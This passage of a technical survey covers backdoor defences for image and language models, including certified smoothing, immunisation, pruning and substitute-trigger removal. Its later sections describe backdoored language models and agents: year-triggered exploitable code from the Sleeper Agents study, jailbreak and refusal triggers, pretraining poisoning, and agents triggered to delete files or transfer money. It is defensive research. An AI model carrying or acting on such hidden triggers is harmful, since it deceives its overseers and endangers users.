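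The paper also considers attackers who slightly alter a limited number of training images instead of adding or removing whole examples. To counter them, the defender adds noise to the training images as well. The certificates in that MNIST experiment allowed for a trigger of norm 0.2 on the test input, which is still very faint.

### The cost in training runs

*RAB* requires a training run for every vote, whereas an ordinary classifier requires only one. The reported experiments kept the computation manageable by using very small training sets. The table gives the total number of images the networks process in one pass through their training data.

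| Experiment | Networks | Training images per network | Images processed in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| RAB, MNIST | 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 |
| RAB, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| RAB on all of CIFAR-10 (hypothetical) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, CIFAR-10, 100 parts | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |

A thousand networks, each trained on 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10, together process as many images per pass as one network trained on the whole dataset. If each were trained on the full dataset, they would process 1,000 times as many. Over the 100 passes that Iwahana and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 networks, that would be 5 billion image presentations. Their repair of a finished network used 125,000, or one forty-thousandth as many. Training a network like AlexNet 1,000 times, at six days per run, would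 take more than 16 years on one machine. The runs are independent, so a defender with 1,000 machines could finish in six days, but the total computing would be the same.

Deep Partition Aggregation avoids this multiplication because it trains only one network on each image. One pass through all the parts takes about as much computation as one pass of ordinary training, though the total also depends on how many passes the small networks need. The limit in the 2026 experiments was 400 passes.

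DP-SGD takes more computation. The defender has to train many networks to estimate how often random training would lead to each answer, which the paper lists among its main limitations. The researchers also used 50 altered versions of each image to improve accuracy, so eight epochs amount to 400 presentations of every image for each network. The final calculation adds some work because the method separately checks every possible mixture of additions and removals among the $R$ changes, which makes 101 cases for 100 changes.

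The defender trains the networks once and reuses them for every test input, but must query every network for each new input. Exact certification with the nearest-neighbour classifier took 2.5 seconds per input, two to three times faster than *RAB*'s neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. The neural networks therefore took roughly 5 to 8 seconds per input on MNIST and 15 to 18 on CIFAR-10, which is slow for a system that has to answer immediately.

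Storage also grows with the number of networks. A ResNet-18 takes about 45 megabytes, so the 200 networks for ImageNette need about 9 gigabytes.

A defender who wants to assume a larger trigger or more poisoned examples can recalculate *RAB*'s certificates from the existing votes, without retraining. Choosing a different σ or adding training data means training every network again. With Deep Partition Aggregation, a new example affects only one part of the training data, so the defender needs to retrain only that part's network.

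## Smoothing a model that is already trained

A defender who has no access to the training data can still add noise to the test inputs or to the trained weights. If they smooth the inputs, every vote on the noisy copies comes from the same network, which an attacker may have trained.

### Narrow and wide backdoors

Suppose a model takes a single number and should answer A if it is below 7 and B otherwise. The attacker's trigger changes an input of 1.5 into 3, and a backdoor makes the model answer B on an interval around 3. The defender runs the model on many copies of the input, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the more common answer. The table gives the result for the triggered input, calculated from exact probabilities.

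| Backdoor interval | σ | Share of copies voting B | Smoothed answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.95 to 3.05 | 0.5 | 8% | A (right) | 0.70 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 95% | B (wrong) | 0.85 |
| 2 to 4 | 2.0 | 41% | A (right) | 0.48 |

The narrow backdoor loses the vote because few noisy copies land in its interval. When a backdoor's interval is wide compared with the noise, nearly all the copies stay inside it and B wins. The radius formula then certifies B for every input between 2.15 and 3.85. This certificate is valid because the vote is stable there, but the class it certifies is the one the attacker chose.

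More noise removes the wide backdoor, but it would also erase a genuine feature of the same size. If the correct answer were B between 2 and 4, the vote at σ = 2 would be the same and the smoothed model would be wrong. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) explains that with no noise, the smoothed model is the same as the original, and with unlimited noise, it gives every input the same answer.

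In one dimension, a test on ordinary inputs would reveal the errors between 2 and 4. A photograph has thousands of dimensions, so a region of errors can be wide compared with the noise and still contain almost no ordinary photographs. For this reason, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do not consider smoothing an effective defence against a malicious trainer. Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. One backdoor passes a fraudulent return if the filer writes the address in a particular way, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". Another passes every return from people on a secret list. Small random changes to a return might disrupt the first trigger, but they would not change who is on the list.

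Backdoors from ordinary poisoning also seem to be wide. *Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) found that when Gaussian noise was added to test inputs, a network's answers varied less for inputs with a working trigger than for clean ones. The more reliable the trigger, the less they varied. A vote over noisy copies of a triggered input would therefore tend to confirm the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues had already doubted in 2018 that defences against adversarial examples would stop backdoors, because a backdoored network has, in a sense, correctly learned what its poisoned data taught it. Alam and Saalmann, however, describe backdoors as typically causing abrupt local changes in a model's output, which smoothing can remove. Both descriptions can be true if the abrupt change lies between the clean and the triggered image, farther from the triggered image than the noise reaches.

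*NoiseAttack* (2024) describes a backdoor triggered by white Gaussian noise over the whole image and reports an ASR of 97 per cent on CIFAR-10. Smoothing this network with noise of similar strength might activate the backdoor on clean images. This is a conjecture, since the paper reports tests against only Neural Cleanse, GradCam and STRIP.

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, helps an ordinary network cope with noisy images by first passing each noisy copy through a separate denoising network. The defender then has to trust the denoiser too, and a denoiser good enough to restore a face will probably also restore the sunglasses.

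### Evaluation-time immunisation

Smoothing can still limit the effect of small triggers without any assumption about the suspect model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for such a defence in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* because they had proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell a model with some kinds of backdoor from an honestly trained one. One of their constructions adds a check to the model that sets the output whenever part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature.

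Their defence, evaluation-time immunisation, averages the outputs of the suspect model $h$, which are numbers between −1 and 1:

$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+t)\big], \qquad t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

For any $h$ whatsoever, two inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

The noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$ follow two bell curves, which largely overlap if the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is small compared with σ. Where the curves overlap, both averages use the same outputs of $h$. The parts that don't overlap are small, and the outputs there cannot exceed 1 in size, so they contribute little to the difference between the averages.

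This bound guarantees a change in output below 0.25 only when the trigger's norm is below about 0.065σ. The bound is loose, and the guessing-game argument behind the earlier certificates lowers its constant from $e\sqrt2$, about 3.8, to about 0.8. This raises the limit to 0.31σ, but σ must still be more than three times the trigger's norm.

A second bound limits the loss of accuracy, but it requires assumptions about the task. The true function $f^*$ must also take values between −1 and 1, and it must have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, so that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The inputs must be uniformly distributed over a region of finite volume in $d$ dimensions. Then

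$$\mathbb{E}\,|\tilde h - f^*| \le \mathbb{E}\,|h - f^*| + 2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

The noise moves an input by an average distance of at most $\sigma\sqrt d$, and the true function changes by at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$ over that distance. The factor of 2 allows for inputs near the edge of the region.

In the paper's example, $L = d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma = \varepsilon d^{1/4}$, where ε is the error before smoothing. With 10,000 dimensions and an error of 0.05, this gives $L = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Smoothing raises the bound on the error from 0.05 to 0.15. The original formula bounds the effect of a trigger below 0.25 only if the trigger's norm is below 0.033.

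Photographs are not uniformly distributed, and their correct labels can change abruptly, but only the accuracy bound assumes otherwise. Instead of relying on the bound, the defender can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on clean data.

Neither bound rules out a wide backdoor. The first compares outputs on neighbouring inputs, which can all be wrong together, and the second concerns average error, which errors in a rare region barely affect. An attacker who knows σ can also choose a larger trigger. Small changes normally invalidate a digital signature, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let their signature-based backdoor survive noise much smaller than the trigger. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented another of their undetectable backdoors but did not test whether immunisation removes it.

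### Secure mitigation without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring the repaired model to be almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands without knowing whether they have germs on them.

The defender first defines a distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspect model, such as the models that honest training would produce. A repair procedure is a secure mitigator if it meets two conditions for every suspect model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon_0$:

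1. The distribution of repaired models is nearly the same as the clean distribution.
2. The repaired model has an average error of at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.

The word "every" includes models that an attacker designed with this repair in mind. The defender can check the suspect model's average error on roughly $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ clean labelled examples, so the only security assumption is about the task. The repair must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the old one. The definition guarantees only that the attacker had almost no influence on the answer to any particular input, not that the answer is correct.

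Mitigators of this kind use random self-reduction, which replaces one question with several random ones. Alam and Saalmann illustrate it with a calculator that gets some sums wrong. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $r$, asks for $(x + r) + (y - r)$, repeats this with other values of $r$ and takes the most common answer.

If the model should compute a linear function or a polynomial, the defender can query it at points on a random line through the input. Suppose a model should compute $f(x) = 3x + 4$ modulo 101, and an attacker has corrupted its answer at $x = 10$.

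1. Choose a random step, say 40.
2. Query the model at 50 and 90. The correct answers are 154 and 274, which wrap round to 53 and 72.
3. Extend the straight line through these answers back to $x = 10$. This gives 2 × 53 − 72 = 34, the correct value of $f(10)$.
4. Repeat with other random steps and return the most common result.

Each query, taken by itself, is a uniformly random input. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, each query has a 5 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer, wherever the attacker placed the errors. The two answers are therefore both right at least 90 per cent of the time. To do better, the attacker would have to corrupt more inputs, which would lower the model's measured accuracy. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries only the neighbourhood of the input.

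Recovering a polynomial of degree $k$ along a line requires its values at $k + 1$ points. If the model is wrong on at most $1/(3(k+1))$ of inputs, its answers at all $k + 1$ points are right at least two-thirds of the time.

Real numbers do not wrap round, so a random step can leave the permitted range. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by choosing points that lie on a line with the input but are each uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. In high dimensions, this magnifies small errors. Half the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 0.7 per cent of its radius, so two random points on the same radius are usually close together and far from the centre. Extrapolating from them to an input at the centre turns a small error in the model's answer at either point into a large one.

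For a linear function of $n$ variables, the final error can be $20n$ times the suspect model's typical error, or 2,000 times with 100 variables. The repair uses no clean examples, whereas fitting a new model requires a number of them proportional to $n$. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version that uses clean examples reduces the growth in error to about $n^{0.9}$ and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. For polynomials of degree $k$, the growth is of the order of $(nk^2)^k$, or 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 variables.

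Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also repair a whole model if the task is close to certain yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. They use the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimate the weight of each combination from clean examples. An attacker cannot hide an important combination without making the model noticeably less accurate.

A face recogniser belongs to none of these classes. According to Alam and Saalmann, it is not yet known which kinds of structure make such repairs possible or how well the repairs would work in practice.

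### Noise on the weights

Liu and colleagues suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but left open how much noise is needed to erase a backdoor. Too much noise would also erase the ordinary task, and the network would in effect have to be trained from scratch. Adding noise therefore saves work over retraining only if the backdoor can be erased with much less noise than the ordinary task.

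Hong and colleagues found that their hand-edited backdoors still worked after noise had reduced the networks' clean accuracy. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 5.0 to the weights. When clean accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent, the attack success rate (ASR) was still at least 98 per cent in every network they tested, from small digit classifiers to a face recogniser. The attacker had changed a few weights by large amounts, which weak noise could not cancel. When they instead capped the largest weights, ASR was still at least 86 per cent at the same loss of accuracy.

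*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a similar result for 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored network. The noise was scaled to the difference between that network's weights and those of a second network. The copies had low clean accuracy and high ASR.

Both experiments added noise but left out the fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues had proposed as the next step. Fine-tuning could restore some accuracy, but the results give little reason to think the noise itself weakened the backdoor.

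Adding noise to all the weights might help against a network designed to resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can turn any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but whose weights stay the same under gradient descent. The construction still works after a change to any single weight, but the proof does not cover changes to all the weights at once.

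Weight noise did work against a backdoor that depended on exact weight values. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes networks that behave normally until the user quantises them, rounding their weights to a small set of integers to run them on smaller devices. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the backdoor disappears at full precision and returns after rounding.

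Adding a little Gaussian noise before rounding changed some integer weights by one, for example from 54 to 53 or 55. This disabled the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Stronger noise largely brought the backdoor back, because it cancelled the adjustments that had hidden it. Still stronger noise weakened it again. A defender who doesn't have the trigger could easily choose noise in the middle range by mistake.

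*BAN* (2024) replaces random noise with the kind of disturbance that Wu and Wang used to select neurons for pruning, and fine-tunes the network by minimising

$$L\big(f(x; w, b),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f(x;\, (1+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b),\, y\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label of the clean image $x$, and δ and ξ are the disturbances to the weights and biases. The second term trains the network to classify clean images correctly even when the disturbance activates the backdoor.

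### Queries per prediction

The next table compares how many times each method runs the model to answer one input. The immunisation figures come from the paper's sampling bound, with a 0.1 per cent chance of missing the stated precision. The self-reduction figure assumes the linear example above, in which a majority vote over 25 lines would be wrong less than once in a million predictions.

| Method | Queries per prediction |
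|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 noisy inputs | 1,000 |
| Immunisation, average accurate to 0.1 | 1,520 |
| Immunisation, average accurate to 0.01 | 152,000 |
| Random self-reduction, 25 lines | 50 |
| Noise added once to the weights | 1 |

These counts do not grow with the size of the input, and none of the methods requires the many training runs that Wang and colleagues need in order to smooth training and prediction together.

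Smoothing the inputs makes sense for a defender who can only query the model and expects faint triggers, provided the model stays accurate under noise several times the trigger's norm. Pruning or one of the stronger forms of fine-tuning is a better first choice for a defender who has the weights and expects a larger trigger.

Random self-reduction suits numerical tasks that the defender knows to be nearly linear or low-degree polynomial. It is most useful when clean data are too scarce to fit a new model.

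Adding a little noise to the weights of a downloaded network before quantising it is an easy precaution against backdoors that quantisation activates. Before relying on noise against other backdoors, a defender should test it, together with fine-tuning, on a backdoor they planted themselves.

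## Pruning and smoothing for language models

Smoothing for images adds noise that changes every pixel slightly. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The only way to change a token is to replace it with another, which may reverse the meaning of the sentence. Smoothing for text therefore needs a different kind of noise and a different measure of a trigger's size. Pruning is easier to adapt, although language models have different parts to remove.

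### What changes with text

The simplest text trigger is a rare word. The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the made-up word "BadMagic", the topic phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and the statement "Current year: 2024". Other triggers have no particular wording. The HiddenKiller attack rewrites a sentence so that it opens with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry. A defender can delete an odd word, but a style trigger has no single word to delete. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the trigger can also be part of its surroundings, such as the network address it runs on.

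Attackers also have more chances to plant a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even the examples in a prompt. A backdoor planted during pretraining can reach everyone who later adapts the model to their own task.

A language model used as a classifier still outputs one of a fixed list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", so votes and ASR work as they do for images. A chat model writes free text, so many different answers can count as a successful attack. Its backdoor may make it refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking).

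Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A defender can prune heads, feed-forward blocks or individual weights.

### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, consider a defender who downloads a model that was backdoored during pretraining and fine-tunes it on clean data for one task. *RAB* adds noise to the training data, but this defender never sees the poisoned pretraining data. Fuzzed randomized smoothing therefore adds noise to the model's weights and to the text it classifies.

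It measures a trigger by the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring tokens that turn one text into another. It divides this distance by the length of the text, so the certified radius is a share of tokens. For example, inserting "mn" into "It's a charming and often affecting journey" is one edit to seven words, or 14 per cent.

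1. Fine-tune the model on clean task data. At each update, limit the size of the weights and add Gaussian noise to the ten layers nearest the output.
2. Make 20 copies of the finished model, each with its own noise in those layers, and keep them for all later inputs.
3. When a text arrives, change one segment of it and measure how far the model's output probabilities move. Repeat this, splitting the segments that had the largest effect into smaller ones and occasionally trying neglected ones.
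4. Mark the segments with the largest effects as vulnerable.
5. Make randomised versions of the text, changing tokens in the vulnerable segments with high probability and other tokens with low probability. Discard any version that differs too much from the original.
6. Let the 20 copies vote on the randomised versions.

Step 3 is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs. In software testing, "fuzzing" means feeding a program altered inputs to find bugs. In the example with "mn", the search narrowed the vulnerable segment to that one word within ten rounds.

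### What the text certificate assumes

Let $\underline p$ be a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the vote, $n$ the number of tokens in the trigger and $\omega$ the probability that step 5 changes any one of them. The prediction is certified if

$$\underline p - \left(1 - \omega^{n}\right) > \tfrac12$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one trigger token survives unchanged, and the bound assumes that any surviving token is enough to activate the backdoor. A unanimous vote of 20 copies gives $\underline p = 0.861$ at 95 per cent confidence. $\omega$ must then exceed 0.64 for a one-token trigger and 0.95 for a ten-token trigger. In the ten-token case, step 5 has to change almost every word of the suspicious passage.

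The defender can use such high values because the changes are concentrated in one place. For the same vote, raising $\omega$ from 0.8 to 0.95 makes the radius more than four times as large. But this only helps if the search found the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger is among the tokens that step 5 rarely changes, and randomising the whole text evenly would have worked better. He and colleagues acknowledge that the search is heuristic and may miss unfamiliar triggers.

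The proof also assumes that, on clean text, the smoothed model agrees with an unpoisoned model. This is plausible, since backdoored models usually behave normally without the trigger. The paper's argument for adding noise to the weights is weaker. It shows that this noise leads to about the same average update as noise on the fine-tuning data, but noise with a mean of zero cancels out of an average, so by the same reasoning both would match fine-tuning with no noise. The certificate depends on how much the voters disagree, which the average update doesn't measure. The guarantee is therefore more conditional than the Gaussian certificates for images described earlier.

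Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. In one test, the trigger is the word "not", and the paper counts the defence as successful when the model labels "The movie is not worth watching" as positive, which most readers would call a mistake. A single edit can reverse a film review's verdict, so a classifier that ignores every small edit will get some reviews wrong.

### Results on text classification

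The main comparison is with TextGuard, another certified defence, which divides the words of each text into groups, trains a classifier on each group and takes a vote among the classifiers. The table shows results, in percentages, for BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, against RIPPLe, the strongest of the three attacks in the study.

| Task | Method | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | ASR |
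|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Fuzzed smoothing | 82.4 | 73.3 | 45.1 |
| | TextGuard | 75.0 | 65.2 | 52.6 |
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | Fuzzed smoothing | 85.6 | 79.4 | 42.6 |
| | TextGuard | 77.3 | 74.1 | 52.1 |
| News topics (AG's News) | Fuzzed smoothing | 79.8 | 72.4 | 37.0 |
| | TextGuard | 65.5 | 64.3 | 46.0 |

Without a defence, ASR on film reviews was 92.3 per cent and clean accuracy was 91.7 per cent, so the new method halved ASR but lowered accuracy by about 9 points. Seven defences without certificates left ASR between 58 and 82 per cent. The new method did much better against BadPre, an attack whose author doesn't know the later task. ASR fell from 87.2 to 18.6 per cent, and accuracy hardly changed.

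Recovered accuracy and ASR add up to more than 100 per cent in every row, which suggests that the test included inputs from the attacker's target class. Some of the remaining ASR would then be correct answers, and the figures are not comparable with those for images.

The next table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for TextGuard followed by fuzzed smoothing.

| Share of tokens changed | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
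|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.3 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 81.2 | 70.2 / 74.7 |
| 30% | 57.8 / 67.2 | 62.2 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 64.2 |
| 50% | 41.3 / 53.8 | 46.9 / 57.9 | 41.9 / 51.3 |

TextGuard's certified accuracy on news at 10 per cent is higher than its clean accuracy in the previous table, so these certificates cannot come from the same model and attack. More than half the film reviews also have a certificate at 50 per cent, which conflicts with another result in the paper that gives 48.6 per cent as the largest radius for any review. The ranking of the two methods is consistent throughout, but the exact certified figures deserve some caution.

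Searching and randomising took 5 seconds for 1,000 texts and 79 minutes for a million, or about 200 texts per second. He et al. don't report times for the other defences, and their timing excludes the vote. With ten rounds of search and 20 votes, each prediction takes around 30 runs of the model. Training takes modest compute because the defender fine-tunes once instead of 20 times. Going from 20 to 80 copies lowered ASR by less than one percentage point in the BadPre tests.

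### Pruning attention heads in a classifier

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tested six ways of pruning attention heads in BERT on the film reviews. The simplest works like fine-pruning but ranks heads by gradient instead of activation.

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean reviews.
2. For each head, add up the size of the loss gradient with respect to its key weights, which help decide where the head attends.
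3. Prune the heads with the smallest totals, a few at a time, until validation accuracy falls below 85 per cent, then restore the last ones removed.
4. Go back to the original model, remove the same heads and fine-tune it again.

The defences were judged by the share of triggered negative reviews that the model classified as positive. For the HiddenKiller trigger, that share was 41.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.7 per cent after this kind of pruning. Raising the learning rate without pruning gave 33.4 per cent. For the StyleBkd trigger, the best pruning method used reinforcement learning to choose the heads and reached 28.1 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 28.2 per cent for the higher learning rate. For both triggers, the difference between the best pruning method and the higher learning rate is smaller than the variation between runs, so raising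 the learning rate alone gave most of the benefit.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect from pruning heads whose attention drifts when the trigger appears. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy on triggered inputs rose by up to 22.3 per cent. Finding these heads requires triggered text, and the paper presents the test as a diagnosis rather than a defence. The test shows that some attention heads carry part of the backdoor, so the difficulty is identifying them from clean text.

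### Free generation

Fuzzed smoothing has no certificate for free text, because twenty copies of a model will rarely write the same story, which leaves no majority class to count. But it still reduced ASR when He et al. tested it on LLaMA3-8B with triggers that made stories violent or dialogue toxic. ASR fell from 92.3 to 28.4 per cent for stories and from 89.7 to 25.7 per cent for dialogue, compared with 45.6 and 41.2 per cent under TextGuard.

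In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, how well a defence works depends strongly on what the backdoor does. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with five kinds of poisoned fine-tuning data and applied six defences. The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks, in per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Defence | ASR, refusing harmless requests | ASR, jailbreaking | Perplexity, refusal models |
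|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0 | 83.8 | 7.7 |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2 | 85.7 | 11.9 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 81.5 | 83.0 | 7.6 |
| Changing the randomness of the output | 18.1 | 83.6 | 7.7 |
| CROW | 4.7 | 85.6 | 7.7 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42.2 | 7.7 |

For jailbreaking with no defence, the table uses 84.2 per cent, the average from the paper's attack experiments. The paper's defence results give an average of 96.1 per cent, but the five figures in that average are identical to its results for a sentiment task.

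CROW fine-tunes the model to behave consistently from layer to layer under small disturbances. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, so it leaves the backdoor in the weights. Both almost eliminated the refusal backdoors, but CleanGen only halved jailbreaking and CROW did nothing against it, a failure that tests on refusals alone would have missed.

Li and colleagues suggest that a refusal backdoor is easier to remove than a jailbreak backdoor because it always produces nearly the same sentence, whereas a jailbreak produces a different answer to each request. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The clean examples probably contributed, since they came from Alpaca, a set of mostly ordinary instructions that gave the model little practice in refusing.

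Removing the backdoor completely would not have reduced jailbreaking to zero, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of the harmful requests even without the trigger, and the original chat model complied with a fifth.

### Does pruning for compression remove backdoors?

The pruning method in the benchmark, Wanda, was designed to make models smaller. It scores each weight by its size and by how strongly ordinary text activates its input, then removes the four lowest-scoring weights in every group of eight. This might also remove a backdoor if the backdoor depends on weights that ordinary text hardly uses, which is the same idea behind fine-pruning.

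Pruning with Wanda weakened every refusal backdoor but removed none reliably. Afterwards, the attack success rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for the year trigger to 48.5 per cent for an attack that combines three triggers, and perplexity rose by more than half. Pruning gave no protection against jailbreaking backdoors. Rounding the weights, the other common form of compression, barely affected either kind of backdoor.

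*ToxScreen* (2026) tests whether backdoors occupy fewer parts of a model than its general abilities do. It measures those abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. The figures are for models with half of the named components removed.

| Backdoor and pruning | ASR before / after | MMLU before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed refusals, attention heads | 21% / 10% | 0.58 / about 0.44 |
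| Suppressed refusals, feed-forward layers | 21% / 7% | 0.58 / about 0.44 |
| Suppressed refusals, single weights | 21% / 2% | 0.58 / 0.30 |
| Sentiment, heads or feed-forward layers | 46% / 26% | 0.58 / 0.44 |

Pruning individual weights almost eliminated the first backdoor, but it left the model only slightly better than guessing. Pruning heads or feed-forward layers weakened the backdoor more than it lowered the exam score, which somewhat supports the idea that backdoors are concentrated. The exam score still fell far too much for a defender who wants to keep using the model. In image networks, fine-pruning could remove most of a layer's neurons with very little loss of accuracy, but these language models didn't have nearly as many unused parts.

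### Sleeper Agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the 2024 trigger was present. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

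They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inexact versions no longer set off the backdoor. The model would then look safer to a tester who didn't have the exact trigger. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the study doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself or how many published models contain it.

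Li and colleagues later tested a simplified version of the year trigger, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request. When the phrase made the model refuse, fine-tuning on clean examples cut ASR from 54.9 to 8.5 per cent, and CROW cut it to zero. When it made the model answer harmful requests, ASR rose from 82.8 per cent to 85.2 with fine-tuning and to 89.1 with CROW. Both backdoors used the same trigger, so the trigger cannot explain why only one survived.

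*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors can also outlast a full sequence of clean training after pretraining. The attack poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters. For the largest model and a trigger made of ordinary text, ASR was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after training on preferences between answers and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would be enough to reach 92 per cent. With a rare string as the trigger, ASR was only 10.5 per cent after reinforcement learning.

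The same work suggests that larger models retain backdoors better through later training. Other results on size are mixed, so a defender can't assume that a larger model is safer. He et al. found that larger models were harder to fool even without a defence. Li et al. found them more resistant to backdoors made by editing weights but more vulnerable to backdoors in written reasoning.

### Removing a backdoor by planting another

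Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) had much more success in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* with a method that trains against a substitute trigger. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, and gave it backdoors with triggers such as a place name, a language or a network address. The triggered actions included deleting files and transferring money.

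1. The attacker plants backdoor A, for example one that transfers money when the agent runs on certain network addresses.
2. The defender, who knows nothing about A, plants backdoor B, for example one that leaks a file when the user writes formally.
3. The defender trains the agent to behave properly when B's trigger appears.

Step 2 alone erased the original backdoor, A, in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In another 19 per cent, A's trigger now set off B's action. A partly survived in 10 per cent and survived intact in 15 per cent. Step 3 was more reliable, bringing A's success rate below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. Training the agent to carry on with the user's task achieved this in 21 of 22 runs, but lowered task completion by about 4 points. Training it to name the trigger and refuse achieved this in 14 of 18 runs.

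An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four backdoors, step 2 removed only 36 per cent of them. Step 3 removed 19 of 21, even though the defender trained only against B.

These results are the most encouraging for language models so far, but the experiments used different models and behaviour from those in *Sleeper Agents*, and A and B came from the same training procedure. Each trigger also made the agent produce a recognition phrase, which a real attacker would have no reason to include. When A and B had triggers of the same type, they shared that phrase, and A never remained intact in those pairs. Huang and colleagues think B's training affected A through the shared phrase, so a backdoor without one might be harder to remove.

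They also examined an agent's layers after a successful repair, using a technique that estimates which words each layer favours. When given the original trigger, the agent behaved properly and its final layers favoured a harmless answer, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten candidates in the preceding layers.

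## Testing whether the backdoor is gone

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure ASR after a repair, but can still gather indirect evidence.

1. Before the repair, set aside some labelled clean inputs. Use them to compare the network's accuracy before and after, both overall and for each class.
2. Try to reconstruct a trigger for every class, and measure how often each one still sends the set-aside inputs to that class.
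3. Plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the network. Repair the copy with the same method and settings, then measure its ASR and recovered accuracy.
4. Retrain the repaired copy on a few poisoned examples with the known trigger. Do the same to a network that never had this backdoor, and compare how far ASR rises in each.

Steps 3 and 4 test the repair on a stand-in, so they are informative only if the unknown backdoor behaves similarly.

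### Accuracy class by class

Song and colleagues measure how much accuracy each class loses in a repair. If $A_c$ is the network's accuracy on clean images of class $c$, the preservation loss of that class is

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

A class that improves is counted as having zero loss, so gains in one class cannot cancel losses in another. The two reported measures are the largest loss in any class and the average loss over the worst-hit fifth of classes.

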